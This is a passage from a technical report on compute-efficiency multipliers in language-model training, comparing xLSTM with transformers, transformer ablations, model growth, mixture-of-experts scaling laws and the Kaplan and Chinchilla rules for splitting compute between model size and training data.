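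*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with transformers of the same type as Meta's Llama 2. The 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest budget is more than six times the 2023 level to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at equal compute throughout the range.

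The exponents were almost the same. Beck and colleagues fitted them separately for different amounts of training text per parameter, and found 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for transformers. They did not subtract an irreducible loss in these fits, so the exponents are not comparable with the 0.067 and 0.093 from the LSTM experiments. The ratio between two architectures in the same study is a better guide. If the two share an irreducible loss, it determines how quickly the multiplier changes:

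| Study | Data | Recurrent network | Ratio of exponents (transformer to recurrent) | Change in the transformer's multiplier when its compute grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droppo and Elibol | Speech | LSTM | 1.18 | × 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text | LSTM | 1.39 | × 2.4 |
| Beck and colleagues | Text | xLSTM | 1.02 to 1.06 | × 1.05 to 1.16 |

The transformer's multiplier over xLSTM is below 1 because xLSTM needs less compute. Taken literally, the exponents mean the transformer slowly catches up. But the differences between the exponents are so small that rounding to three decimal places accounts for a noticeable part of them.

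Much of xLSTM's advantage comes from the compute that attention requires in a transformer, which grows with the square of the context length. The corresponding compute in xLSTM grows only linearly. Beck and colleagues trained most of their models with a context of 8,192 tokens. When they compared the best models for each compute budget, both architectures fell close to a single curve of loss against model size. xLSTM did better because its operations took less compute, so a larger model fit within the same budget. Its advantage grew with context length.

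The compute that attention requires may also explain why the transformer's exponent was slightly higher. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention over 8,192 tokens adds about 89 percent to the compute of a transformer that is 768 units wide, but only about 17 percent at a width of 4,096. This share shrinks as transformers grow, which makes their loss fall faster with compute. In the experiments with 128 tokens, attention would have added only about 4 percent for the widest transformer, so a recurrent network gains little from operations that need less compute in such short sequences.

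The tuning in this comparison may have favoured xLSTM, because Beck and colleagues trained both architectures with a recipe developed for it, although they tuned the learning rates for selected sizes. Several of them work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. They also measured only loss, so their results don't show whether xLSTM does equally well on tasks that require exact recall from a long text. They cite earlier work by Shen and colleagues in which other linear-cost architectures also scaled about as well as transformers.

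These results make it unlikely that recurrence itself causes a lower exponent. They do not contradict the LSTM experiments, because xLSTM and the other newer designs differ from the LSTM of 2017. That original LSTM differs from both newer architectures in its depth, its feedforward layers and the way it stores earlier text, and any of these could contribute to its slower improvement. Gundlach and colleagues measured one multiplier for all the changes between a one-layer LSTM and a transformer, so their experiments do not show how much of it comes from attention.

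## Changes to the transformer since 2017

Today's transformers follow the same overall plan as the 2017 original. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a feedforward step that processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Many changes since 2017 alter details inside these steps, and their compute savings seem roughly constant across scales. Some newer designs change how layers use the residual stream, and at least one gives a saving that grows with compute.

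Gundlach and colleagues tested four older changes by training a "retro" transformer with 2017-style parts at the same small sizes as their modern one. The exponent was 0.089 for the retro version and 0.093 for the modern one, a far smaller gap than the one between LSTMs and transformers. They also swapped single parts in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tried several learning rates for each version, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

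| Part | Older version | Newer version | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function in the feedforward step | GeLU, a smooth curve applied to each value | SwiGLU, which uses one set of values to scale another | 1.17 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal: adds a fixed wave pattern to each token | Rotary: rotates the numbers that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position | 1.44 |
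| Placement of normalization | After each step, on the residual stream itself | Before each step, on its input only | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm, which centres and rescales | RMSNorm, which only rescales | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the updates during training | Inverse square root | Cosine | Below 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues treat all these gains as constant. They reasoned that no single part can change the exponent much if all of them together barely change it, and did not fit a separate scaling curve for each part. This is plausible, although two parts with opposite effects could cancel each other out. The multipliers may also depend on the set-up. For rotary encoding, other estimates range from 10 to 70 percent, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to vary with the length of the text.

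### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, although multiplying the gains of the separate parts gives a prediction of 3.55 times.

One proposed explanation for the shortfall is that putting an old part into a modern transformer loses the benefit of the new part and also creates a mismatch with the rest. Similarly, a modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did. Each ablation includes such a mismatch, so multiplying the results of several ablations counts losses that a transformer built entirely from old parts never had.

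Multiplying gains can also mislead when researchers measure them by adding techniques to an old model instead of removing them from a new one. If two techniques solve the same problem, each gives its full gain when added alone, but the second contributes little once the first is in place. Multiplying published gains from different papers can therefore overstate their combined effect, and the error can grow with the number of techniques.

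The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from the fitted scaling curves, but Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7 for the same comparison using individual training curves. The second figure may be fairer to compare with the ablations, which also compare individual runs. A modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the fits begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so reading the fitted curves at that loss requires extrapolation. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by a factor of 2.7 if the total comes from the fitted curves, and by 1.3 if it comes from the individual training curves.

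### Whether published gains carry over

Many published improvements to the transformer fail to appear in someone else's code. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reimplemented dozens of modifications in one Google codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The models were comparable to a baseline of 223 million parameters, trained with almost the same settings, and tested on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

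The successful changes were mostly of three kinds. Some were minor, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Others added parameters or slowed the model down. The rest came from the same codebase the team used for its tests, which suggested that gains depend on implementation details. To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

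That study compared models at essentially one scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture changed with scale. For example, the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size it had a higher loss (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used slightly more compute per pass.

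Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each architecture's loss as compute increased. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54. The Performer, which approximates attention so that the computation it needs grows only linearly with text length, had a slope of 0.25. It started behind the standard transformer and fell further behind as compute increased.

Smaller differences in slope are harder to interpret. A transformer with gated feedforward steps, which are closely related to SwiGLU, had a slope of 0.49. A lead in loss narrows with scale even when the multiplier is constant, so this slope doesn't necessarily mean that the gain shrinks. The gain may shrink, though, because the gated model's lead in loss fell from 0.12 at the smallest size to zero at the largest, where it and the standard transformer used similar compute. But the smallest gated model had about 60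 percent more parameters than its standard counterpart, and every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of size.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, using the same training recipe for all, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline with three different random seeds. Only two modifications passed a strict test of significance. One of them, HybridNorm, applies normalization after the feedforward step but before attention. At 3 billion parameters, its training broke down with all three seeds, although a different recipe might have prevented this.

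Seven other modifications beat the baseline at both 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. Their order changed, and all seven leads were larger at 3 billion. The gains seem to grow with scale, but Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unusually low score on that run would have inflated all seven leads. They also trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger models were further from compute-optimal training.

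### The boundary operator and model growth

Chen and colleagues' work on model growth gives the clearest evidence of an architectural change whose saving grows with compute. They start from a problem with depth. When normalization applies only to the input of each step, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so each new layer contributes a smaller share of the total. Deep layers may then barely affect the prediction. Compute-optimal models get deeper as budgets increase, so this waste could grow with scale.

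Their boundary operator addresses it with a small change to a standard transformer. They divide the layers into three groups of similar size: a prelude, a core and a coda. They keep a copy of the prelude's output, e. Before the core and again before the coda, they replace the residual stream h with

Norm(h) + α·e

The normalization returns the stream to a standard size, so later layers can again change it noticeably. Adding e, scaled by a constant α, gives those layers access to the early representation of the text again. The operator adds no parameters and almost no compute.

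Model growth addresses a different kind of waste. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a deep model may spend compute on layers it cannot yet use. Chen and colleagues therefore add layers during training:

1. They build a model with a prelude, two cores in sequence and a coda, with the boundary operator between the groups.
2. They train it for between half and four-fifths of the run.
3. They copy the two trained cores and place the copies after the originals, so that the text passes through four cores.
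4. They continue training the whole model, and the copies develop separately from the originals.

Their largest model went from 35 layers and 5 billion parameters to 53 layers and 7.4 billion parameters in this way.

Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately and measured these multipliers:

| Change | Compared with | At 10¹⁸ FLOP | At 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator alone | Standard transformer | 1.12 | 1.25 |
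| Operator and two cores, no growth | Standard transformer | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and growth from two to four cores | Standard transformer | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Separate weights for each core | Two cores that share weights | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Deeper, narrower shape | Standard transformer | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |

Growth accounts for only part of the 1.55. Compared with the model that has two cores throughout, growth gives a multiplier of 1.09 at the lower budget and 1.16 at the higher one. Growth also improved the exponent in models without the boundary operator, so the two changes work independently.

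The last two rows of the table show constant gains. Making the models even deeper brought no consistent further gain, so extra layers alone do not explain the rising multipliers.

Other experiments support the wasted-depth explanation. When Chen and colleagues widened models but kept them at 11 layers, the operator's gain became constant. They also estimated how many layers a model really uses by turning the residual stream after each layer into a prediction and finding the layer where it came close to the final one. At 10²⁰ FLOP, this was layer 20 in a plain deep transformer, layer 24 in an equally deep one with the operator, and layer 36 in the grown model. This measure is rough because later layers can still refine the prediction.

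Whether the gain keeps rising also depends on how the developer enlarges the model. When Chen and colleagues enlarged only the core and left the prelude and coda unchanged in size, the operator's advantage peaked and then declined.

### How far the trend might continue

Chen and colleagues trained the 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest fitted budget, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They did not train a standard transformer with that much compute, so the multiplier of 1.8 at this budget compares the grown model with an extrapolation of the standard transformer's curve. The multiplier would be smaller if a standard transformer trained at this budget also had a lower loss than forecast.

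They project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the budget of a modern frontier run. This extends the curves by almost four more orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues estimate that the standard error of each exponent is below 0.001. With the standard transformer's curve anchored at 10¹⁹ FLOP, an error of 0.001 in its exponent would change the projection by about 14 percent. The greater risk to the projection is that one of the curves bends before 10²⁵ FLOP.

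The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters on the CORE benchmark, using about 20 times less compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison indicative, because the two models used different training data and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. Most of the factor of 20 must come from other improvements, since growth and the operator account for a factor of only 1.8 in Chen and colleagues' curves.

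These results are closer to those of Gundlach and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Growth and the operator together raise the exponent by about 5 percent, from 0.1113 to 0.1168. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 4 to 5 percent increase from the retro to the modern transformer as negligible, which is reasonable next to the 39 percent gap between LSTMs and transformers. But if the increase is real, the multiplier for the four older changes would nearly double between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

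Chen and colleagues have better evidence that their small difference is real. They trained models over a hundredfold range of compute and tuned many settings for each architecture. Gundlach and colleagues trained their transformers over roughly a twentyfold range and tuned only the learning rate separately for each family.

### New designs for the residual stream

Developers of some of the largest models have also changed the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, uses a form of hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones and mix them using learned weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses attention residuals, which give each layer a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with more weight on the useful ones, instead of a plain sum.

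*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) lets each layer make four such selections and combine them. One selection uses the earlier outputs unchanged, and the other three use versions blended over the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The paper compares the designs at four model sizes, with all designs of a given size trained on the same number of tokens. The average multiplier over a standard transformer was 1.58 for the multi-stream design, 1.35 for ordinary attention residuals and 1.30 for hyper-connections.

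These averages do not show whether the gains are constant across scales. An average of 1.58 could come from a multiplier that stays at 1.58 or from one that rises from 1.4 to 1.8. In benchmarks of larger models, the new design led the standard transformer by 8.2 points at 18 billion parameters and by 7.8 points at 28 billion. Between the same two sizes, the lead of attention residuals rose from 4.3 to 4.8 points, and that of hyper-connections fell from 4.2 to 2.8. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a constant lead in points need not mean a constant saving in compute.

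Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result for attention residuals. In their models with 1.2 billion parameters, the technique raised the loss by 13 percent and lowered the average benchmark score by 6 points, far more than chance could explain. The results were similarly bad at 3 billion parameters. Hyper-connections also lowered scores at 1.2 billion parameters, and training with them broke down at 3 billion.

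The difference probably comes from the implementation or the training recipe. Zhao and colleagues used standard transformers and did not tune the recipe for each design, while Qin and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues also say that their version of hyper-connections leaves out part of the original mixing. Moonshot used attention residuals in a model with over a trillion parameters, so the technique is unlikely to be harmful in general. It could still hurt small models and help large ones, but a fair test of this would need to use the same implementation at each size and tune it separately.

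## Mixture-of-experts models

The transformers described so far use nearly all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so developers can add parameters without raising the compute per token. Researchers disagree about how much training compute this saves and whether the saving shrinks or grows with scale.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

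A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feedforward step of a transformer with many alternative versions of it, called experts, and adds a small network called a router. It handles each token as follows:

1. The router gives every expert a score, based on the numbers that currently represent the token.
2. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores, often only one or two in early models.
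3. The selected experts process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, weighted by their scores.

Selecting an expert is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives no direct signal about how to change the router's scores. But each score also scales an expert's output, so training can adjust it. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use or force an even assignment.

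In a standard transformer, the feedforward step holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters and attention holds the rest. If 64 experts of the same size replace the feedforward step and each token uses one, the layer stores 43 times as many parameters as it uses on any token. The compute per token barely changes, because the router is small.

A model's total parameters include every expert, but its training compute depends on its active parameters, which are those that process a given token. The activation ratio is the share of experts that process each token. Sparsity is the share left unused, which some papers measure as a share of experts and others as a share of parameters.

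Granularity is how finely a developer divides the experts. At a granularity of 8, the layer has eight times as many experts, each an eighth of the standard size, and uses eight times as many per token. Only the router's compute changes, but the router can choose from many more combinations of experts.

*Towards Greater Leverage*, by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, introduces the term "efficiency leverage" for the compute multiplier of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense one. A dense model is an ordinary transformer that uses all its parameters.

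### The prediction that the advantage fades

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, compared 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 200 billion parameters. They tested three routing methods, six model sizes and between 2 and 512 experts, and fitted this formula:

log L = a·log N + b·log x + c·log N·log x + d

N is the number of active parameters, and x is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off when there are very few or very many. Both a and b are negative, so a larger model and more experts each lower the loss. The coefficient c is positive, so the benefit of extra experts shrinks as the model grows.

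For the best routing method, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. Doubling x lowers the loss by about 2.5 percent at 100 million active parameters and by 1.2 percent at 10 billion, but has no effect at about a trillion. Clark and colleagues estimate that the benefit disappears at 937 billion for the best method, and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two.

The same formula gives the leverage. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the leverage is the size of the equally good dense model divided by the number of active parameters. With 64 experts, the leverage falls from about 4.6 at 100 million active parameters to 2.1 at 10 billion and 1 at a trillion.

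That amount of text was 130 billion tokens, which is 1,300 tokens per parameter for a model with 100 million active parameters and would be 0.13 for one with a trillion. Chinchilla, which was close to compute-optimal, had 20 tokens per parameter. Clark and colleagues warned that their crossover points hold only for 130 billion tokens, and expected the points to rise with more tokens.

### Why later studies found the opposite

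Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, questioned two of the earlier study's choices: the fixed amount of text and the fixed size of the experts. They ran more than 100 experiments with 16 billion to 130 billion tokens and granularities from 1 to 16. In the main experiments, the experts together held 64 times as many parameters as a standard feedforward step. Their formula is:

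L = E + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and G the granularity. Smaller experts reduce the part of the loss that depends on model size. The formula fitted for dense models is the same but has no granularity term.

The fitted exponent for training tokens was 0.147 with experts and 0.127 without, so mixture-of-experts models gained more from extra text. Their advantage grew with compute when each model had its best split between size and data. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. They expect that factor to exceed 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP.

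They attribute the earlier result to undertraining. If a mixture-of-experts model grows but its training text does not, it eventually becomes so undertrained that a dense model does better. But their fitted law does not reproduce this reversal. With their published coefficients, the mixture-of-experts model has the lower loss at 130 billion tokens, whatever its size.

The shape of the 2022 formula may be part of the explanation. If the amount of text is fixed, enlarging a model reduces only the part of the loss that depends on size. The irreducible loss and the loss due to limited text remain, so any improvement to the size-dependent part becomes a smaller percentage of the total. The 2022 formula has no irreducible loss and extends this shrinking percentage in a straight line, so it must eventually predict no improvement and then a disadvantage.

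Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, combined the two sets of findings in one formula:

L = a·x^δ·N^(α + γ·ln x) + b·x^ω·D^(β + ζ·ln x) + E

N is again the number of active parameters, and x is the adjusted number of experts. Removing the data term and the irreducible loss gives Clark and colleagues' formula. In the full formula, the benefit of experts can shrink as the model grows and rise with the amount of training text, so the overall trend depends on how a developer splits compute between model size and training text.

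Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. When each model used its best split of compute between parameters and tokens, the saving over dense models grew with both compute and the number of experts.

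This result helps separate the two causes that Krajewski and colleagues proposed. Ludziejewski and colleagues still found a growing advantage with standard-sized experts, so the fixed amount of text probably matters more than the fixed expert size. Expert size may still add to the growth. Krajewski and colleagues calculated that the best granularity rises from 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 64 at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

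### A formula for the leverage

The Ling team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, mostly using between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. They first worked out, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models, how the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data change with compute. They then varied one feature of the experts at a time.

The activation ratio mattered most. With compute per token held constant, the loss kept falling as the ratio dropped from 100 percent to 0.8 percent, the lowest value tested. The best granularity was about 12 and changed little with the compute budget. Keeping one expert active for every token helped slightly. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) also found that larger, sparser models do better at a fixed compute budget.

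*Towards Greater Leverage* combines these results in one formula:

leverage = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

Â is the activation ratio plus about 0.016, an adjustment that limits the benefit of extreme sparsity. C is the mixture-of-experts model's training compute, and G is its granularity. The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. The formula reproduces the paper's prediction when the logarithm of compute is base 10 and the logarithm of granularity is base 2.

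For a model with an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a granularity of 12, Â is 0.047 and the two granularity terms add up to −0.205.

| Compute (FLOP) | Exponent | Leverage | Compute a dense model would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.23 − 1.522 − 0.205 = −0.497 | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 1.23 − 1.674 − 0.205 = −0.649 | 7.2 | 7.2 × 10²² |

A less sparse model has lower leverage, which also grows more slowly with compute. With an activation ratio of 12.5 percent and a granularity of 2, the leverage is 2.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.9 at 10²². Each tenfold increase in compute raises it by 16 percent, compared with 26 percent for the sparser model.

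The scaling curves behind these results omit the irreducible loss, but this is unlikely to have caused the growth in compute savings. At equal compute, the better method is closer to the irreducible loss, where total loss falls more slowly. Fitting a power law without an irreducible loss would therefore give the better method a smaller exponent and make a constant saving appear to shrink with scale.

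### The validation run

The prediction is for 10²² FLOP, about 30 times the largest budget in the main experiments. To test it, the Ling team trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. The dense model has 6.1 billion parameters, all active, so it used about seven times as much compute.

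The final losses of Ling-mini-beta and the dense model differed by about 0.01. On the scaling curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, that difference corresponds to roughly 20 percent of the dense model's compute budget, so the result is consistent with a leverage between about 6 and 9. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks and the dense model averaged 44.0, but on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 and the dense model scored 48.0.

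This is good evidence for a leverage of about 7 on loss at this scale. The team ran the comparison at only one budget, so it doesn't show whether the leverage grows with scale. Both models, like those used to derive the formula, were trained on several times the compute-optimal amount of text, so the leverage could differ for compute-optimal training.

More recent work covers sparser models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), Sarkar, Tang and Zha, working at Amazon, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed number of FLOP, the fitted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest in their range. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits a law with five variables, including total parameters, active parameters, training tokens and granularity. No earlier law in its comparison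 covers all five. In their paper on model growth, Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 mixture-of-experts model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. Its savings grow with scale, though its developers used proprietary data.

### Why estimates of the multiplier differ

Gundlach and colleagues use a constant multiplier of 2 for mixture-of-experts models in their estimate of past progress. They took this figure from published comparisons rather than measuring it, because routing and balancing are hard to study in very small models. One of those comparisons, a study of image models by Riquelme and colleagues, found slightly less than 2. Gundlach and colleagues treat 2 as an upper bound, and acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might give gains that depend on scale. Their estimate covers only methods up to 2023.

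Forethought objected in August 2026 that the gain is probably larger and grows with compute, citing the estimated multipliers of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These two estimates cannot describe the same model, because a multiplier that grows with compute would be higher at 10²² FLOP than at 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Source | Type of mixture-of-experts model | Leverage near 10²⁰ FLOP | Leverage near 10²² FLOP |
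|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 64 experts, one active, 130 billion tokens | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1.6 percent active, best granularity | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | 3.1 percent active, granularity 12 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | 12.5 percent active, granularity 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Various, from published comparisons | At most 2 | At most 2 |

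Differences in sparsity and granularity can explain much of the gap between multipliers of 2 and 7. The Ling team's formula gives a multiplier close to 2 for a model with a few large experts at 10²⁰ FLOP, so 2 is reasonable for many older designs at moderate scale. It is too low for a large run with many small experts.

Sparsity explains much less of the gap between 7 and 20. The Ling team point out that Krajewski and colleagues used sparser models and defined granularity differently, so their granularity of 16 corresponds to 8 under the Ling team's definition. Entering an activation ratio of 1.6 percent and a granularity of 8 into the Ling team's formula gives a leverage of only about 5.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is still lower than 20 by a factor of almost 4.

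The baseline and the fitting method are likely causes of the rest. Krajewski and colleagues used uniform training settings, whereas the Ling team adjusted theirs to each compute budget and type of model. If the uniform settings suited dense models less well than mixture-of-experts models, they would inflate the multiplier. Extrapolation also adds uncertainty. The largest mixture-of-experts models in Krajewski and colleagues' main experiments had fewer than 100 million active parameters, so none of those runs can have used more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

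The multiplier of 40 is even less certain. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of 0.47, far below the usual estimates of 1.7 to 2.0 for web text. At 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, their formula predicts a loss of 1.5, which is below the minimum possible loss under those usual estimates. Their printed coefficients, which are rounded, also give a multiplier closer to 30 than 40 at this scale. The Ling team's estimate is more reliable for the budgets in the table because it is based on more careful tuning and a direct test near 10²² FLOP.

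### Memory and running time

These multipliers count only arithmetic operations, but a mixture-of-experts model also needs memory for its inactive experts. Ling-mini-beta uses one-seventh of the compute of the dense model it matches but has almost three times as many parameters.

The advantage can disappear at large scale if memory is limited. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that must run on a single H100, an Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The best number is at least 32 for a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, 16 for 10²², 8 for 10²³ and 1 (a dense model) for 10²⁴. With eight H100s, it is 16 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Memory limits don't always favour dense models, though. In a test of models with 1.1 billion total parameters each, trained with equal compute, those with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one.

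The saving in chip time can also be smaller than the saving in FLOP. Chips in a large cluster must send tokens to whichever chips hold the selected experts, and may sit idle while they wait. Utilization is the fraction of a cluster's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. The saving in chip time is the leverage times the ratio of the mixture-of-experts model's utilization to the dense model's. For example, if the leverage were 7 and the mixture-of-experts model had half the dense model's utilization, the saving in chip time would be a factor of 3.5.

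Sarkar and colleagues show that the best sparsity for a mixture-of-experts model can depend on hardware time as well as FLOP. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, their scaling law predicts the lowest loss at the highest sparsity in its range, 98.5 percent. They then considered a cluster of four servers running for five days, on which models with a sparsity above 96 percent ran too inefficiently to complete that many FLOP. When they limited each model's training text to what the cluster could process in that time, the best sparsity was below the maximum, and the predicted loss was 0.031 lower than for the sparsest model. In test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking also changed when they compared models by hardware time instead of FLOP.

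## Dividing compute between model size and data

The advantage of mixture-of-experts models depends partly on how a developer splits compute between model size and training text. A better split can also save compute without a change to the architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed increasing model size and training text about equally. The two rules give the same split at one compute budget and increasingly different splits above and below it, so the saving from switching to the newer rule changes with scale.

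### The two rules

Under the older rule, the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They concluded that developers should train very large models and stop early, when the loss is still about 10 percent above the lowest value the model could reach.

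Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. They trained each model size for four lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. Finally, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the results. The three methods found that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has roughly three times as many parameters and trains on roughly three times as many tokens.

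They also compared the rules directly by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size their rule recommended, finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, close to the size they derived from the older rule.

### A multiplier from the split alone

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L(N, D) = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

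The first term is the loss due to limited model size, the second is the loss due to limited training text, and 1.69 is the irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this formula is true and calculate how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule:

1. For a budget of C, the older rule gives N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27.
2. Putting these values into the formula gives the loss L.
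3. With the best split, a developer could reach the same loss with 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP.
4. Dividing C by this amount gives the multiplier M.

Together, these steps give:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

At 10²³ FLOP, for example, the older rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Limited model size adds 0.056 to the loss, and limited text adds 0.371. According to the formula, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on 380 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the multiplier is 7.3.

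| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the older rule | Best number of parameters under the formula | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million | 10 million | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 230 million | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 650 million | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion | 15 billion | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion | 120 billion | 46 |

The two rules give the same split near 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The older rule makes models too small at smaller budgets and too large at larger ones. The loss changes little near the best split, so the multiplier stays below 1.3 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

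At large budgets, most of the reducible loss under the older rule comes from training on too little text. This part of the loss falls only as C^(−0.076), where C is compute, while the reducible loss with the best split between model size and data falls as C^(−0.154). Using the older rule therefore has much the same effect as using a method with a smaller scaling exponent, even though the architecture is the same.

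Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler approximation for budgets from roughly 10²³ FLOP upward:

M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10⁻¹² · C^0.508

At 10²³ FLOP, the approximation gives 3.0, while the exact value is 7.3. The approximation leaves out the loss due to limited model size, which at that budget is 15 percent as large as the loss due to limited text. Raising the sum to the power of 6.5 turns this omission into an error of a factor of 2.5. At 10²⁵ FLOP the approximation is closer, giving 31 when the exact value is 46.

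All these multipliers are listed by the compute of the run that follows the older rule. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is instead the compute of the run with the best split, the multiplier is about 7 rather than 3.7.

### Why small runs gave the wrong rule

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result, then corrected its likely causes one at a time. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, and estimated the best model size for compute budgets from about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

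| Training and analysis | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the older set-up | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
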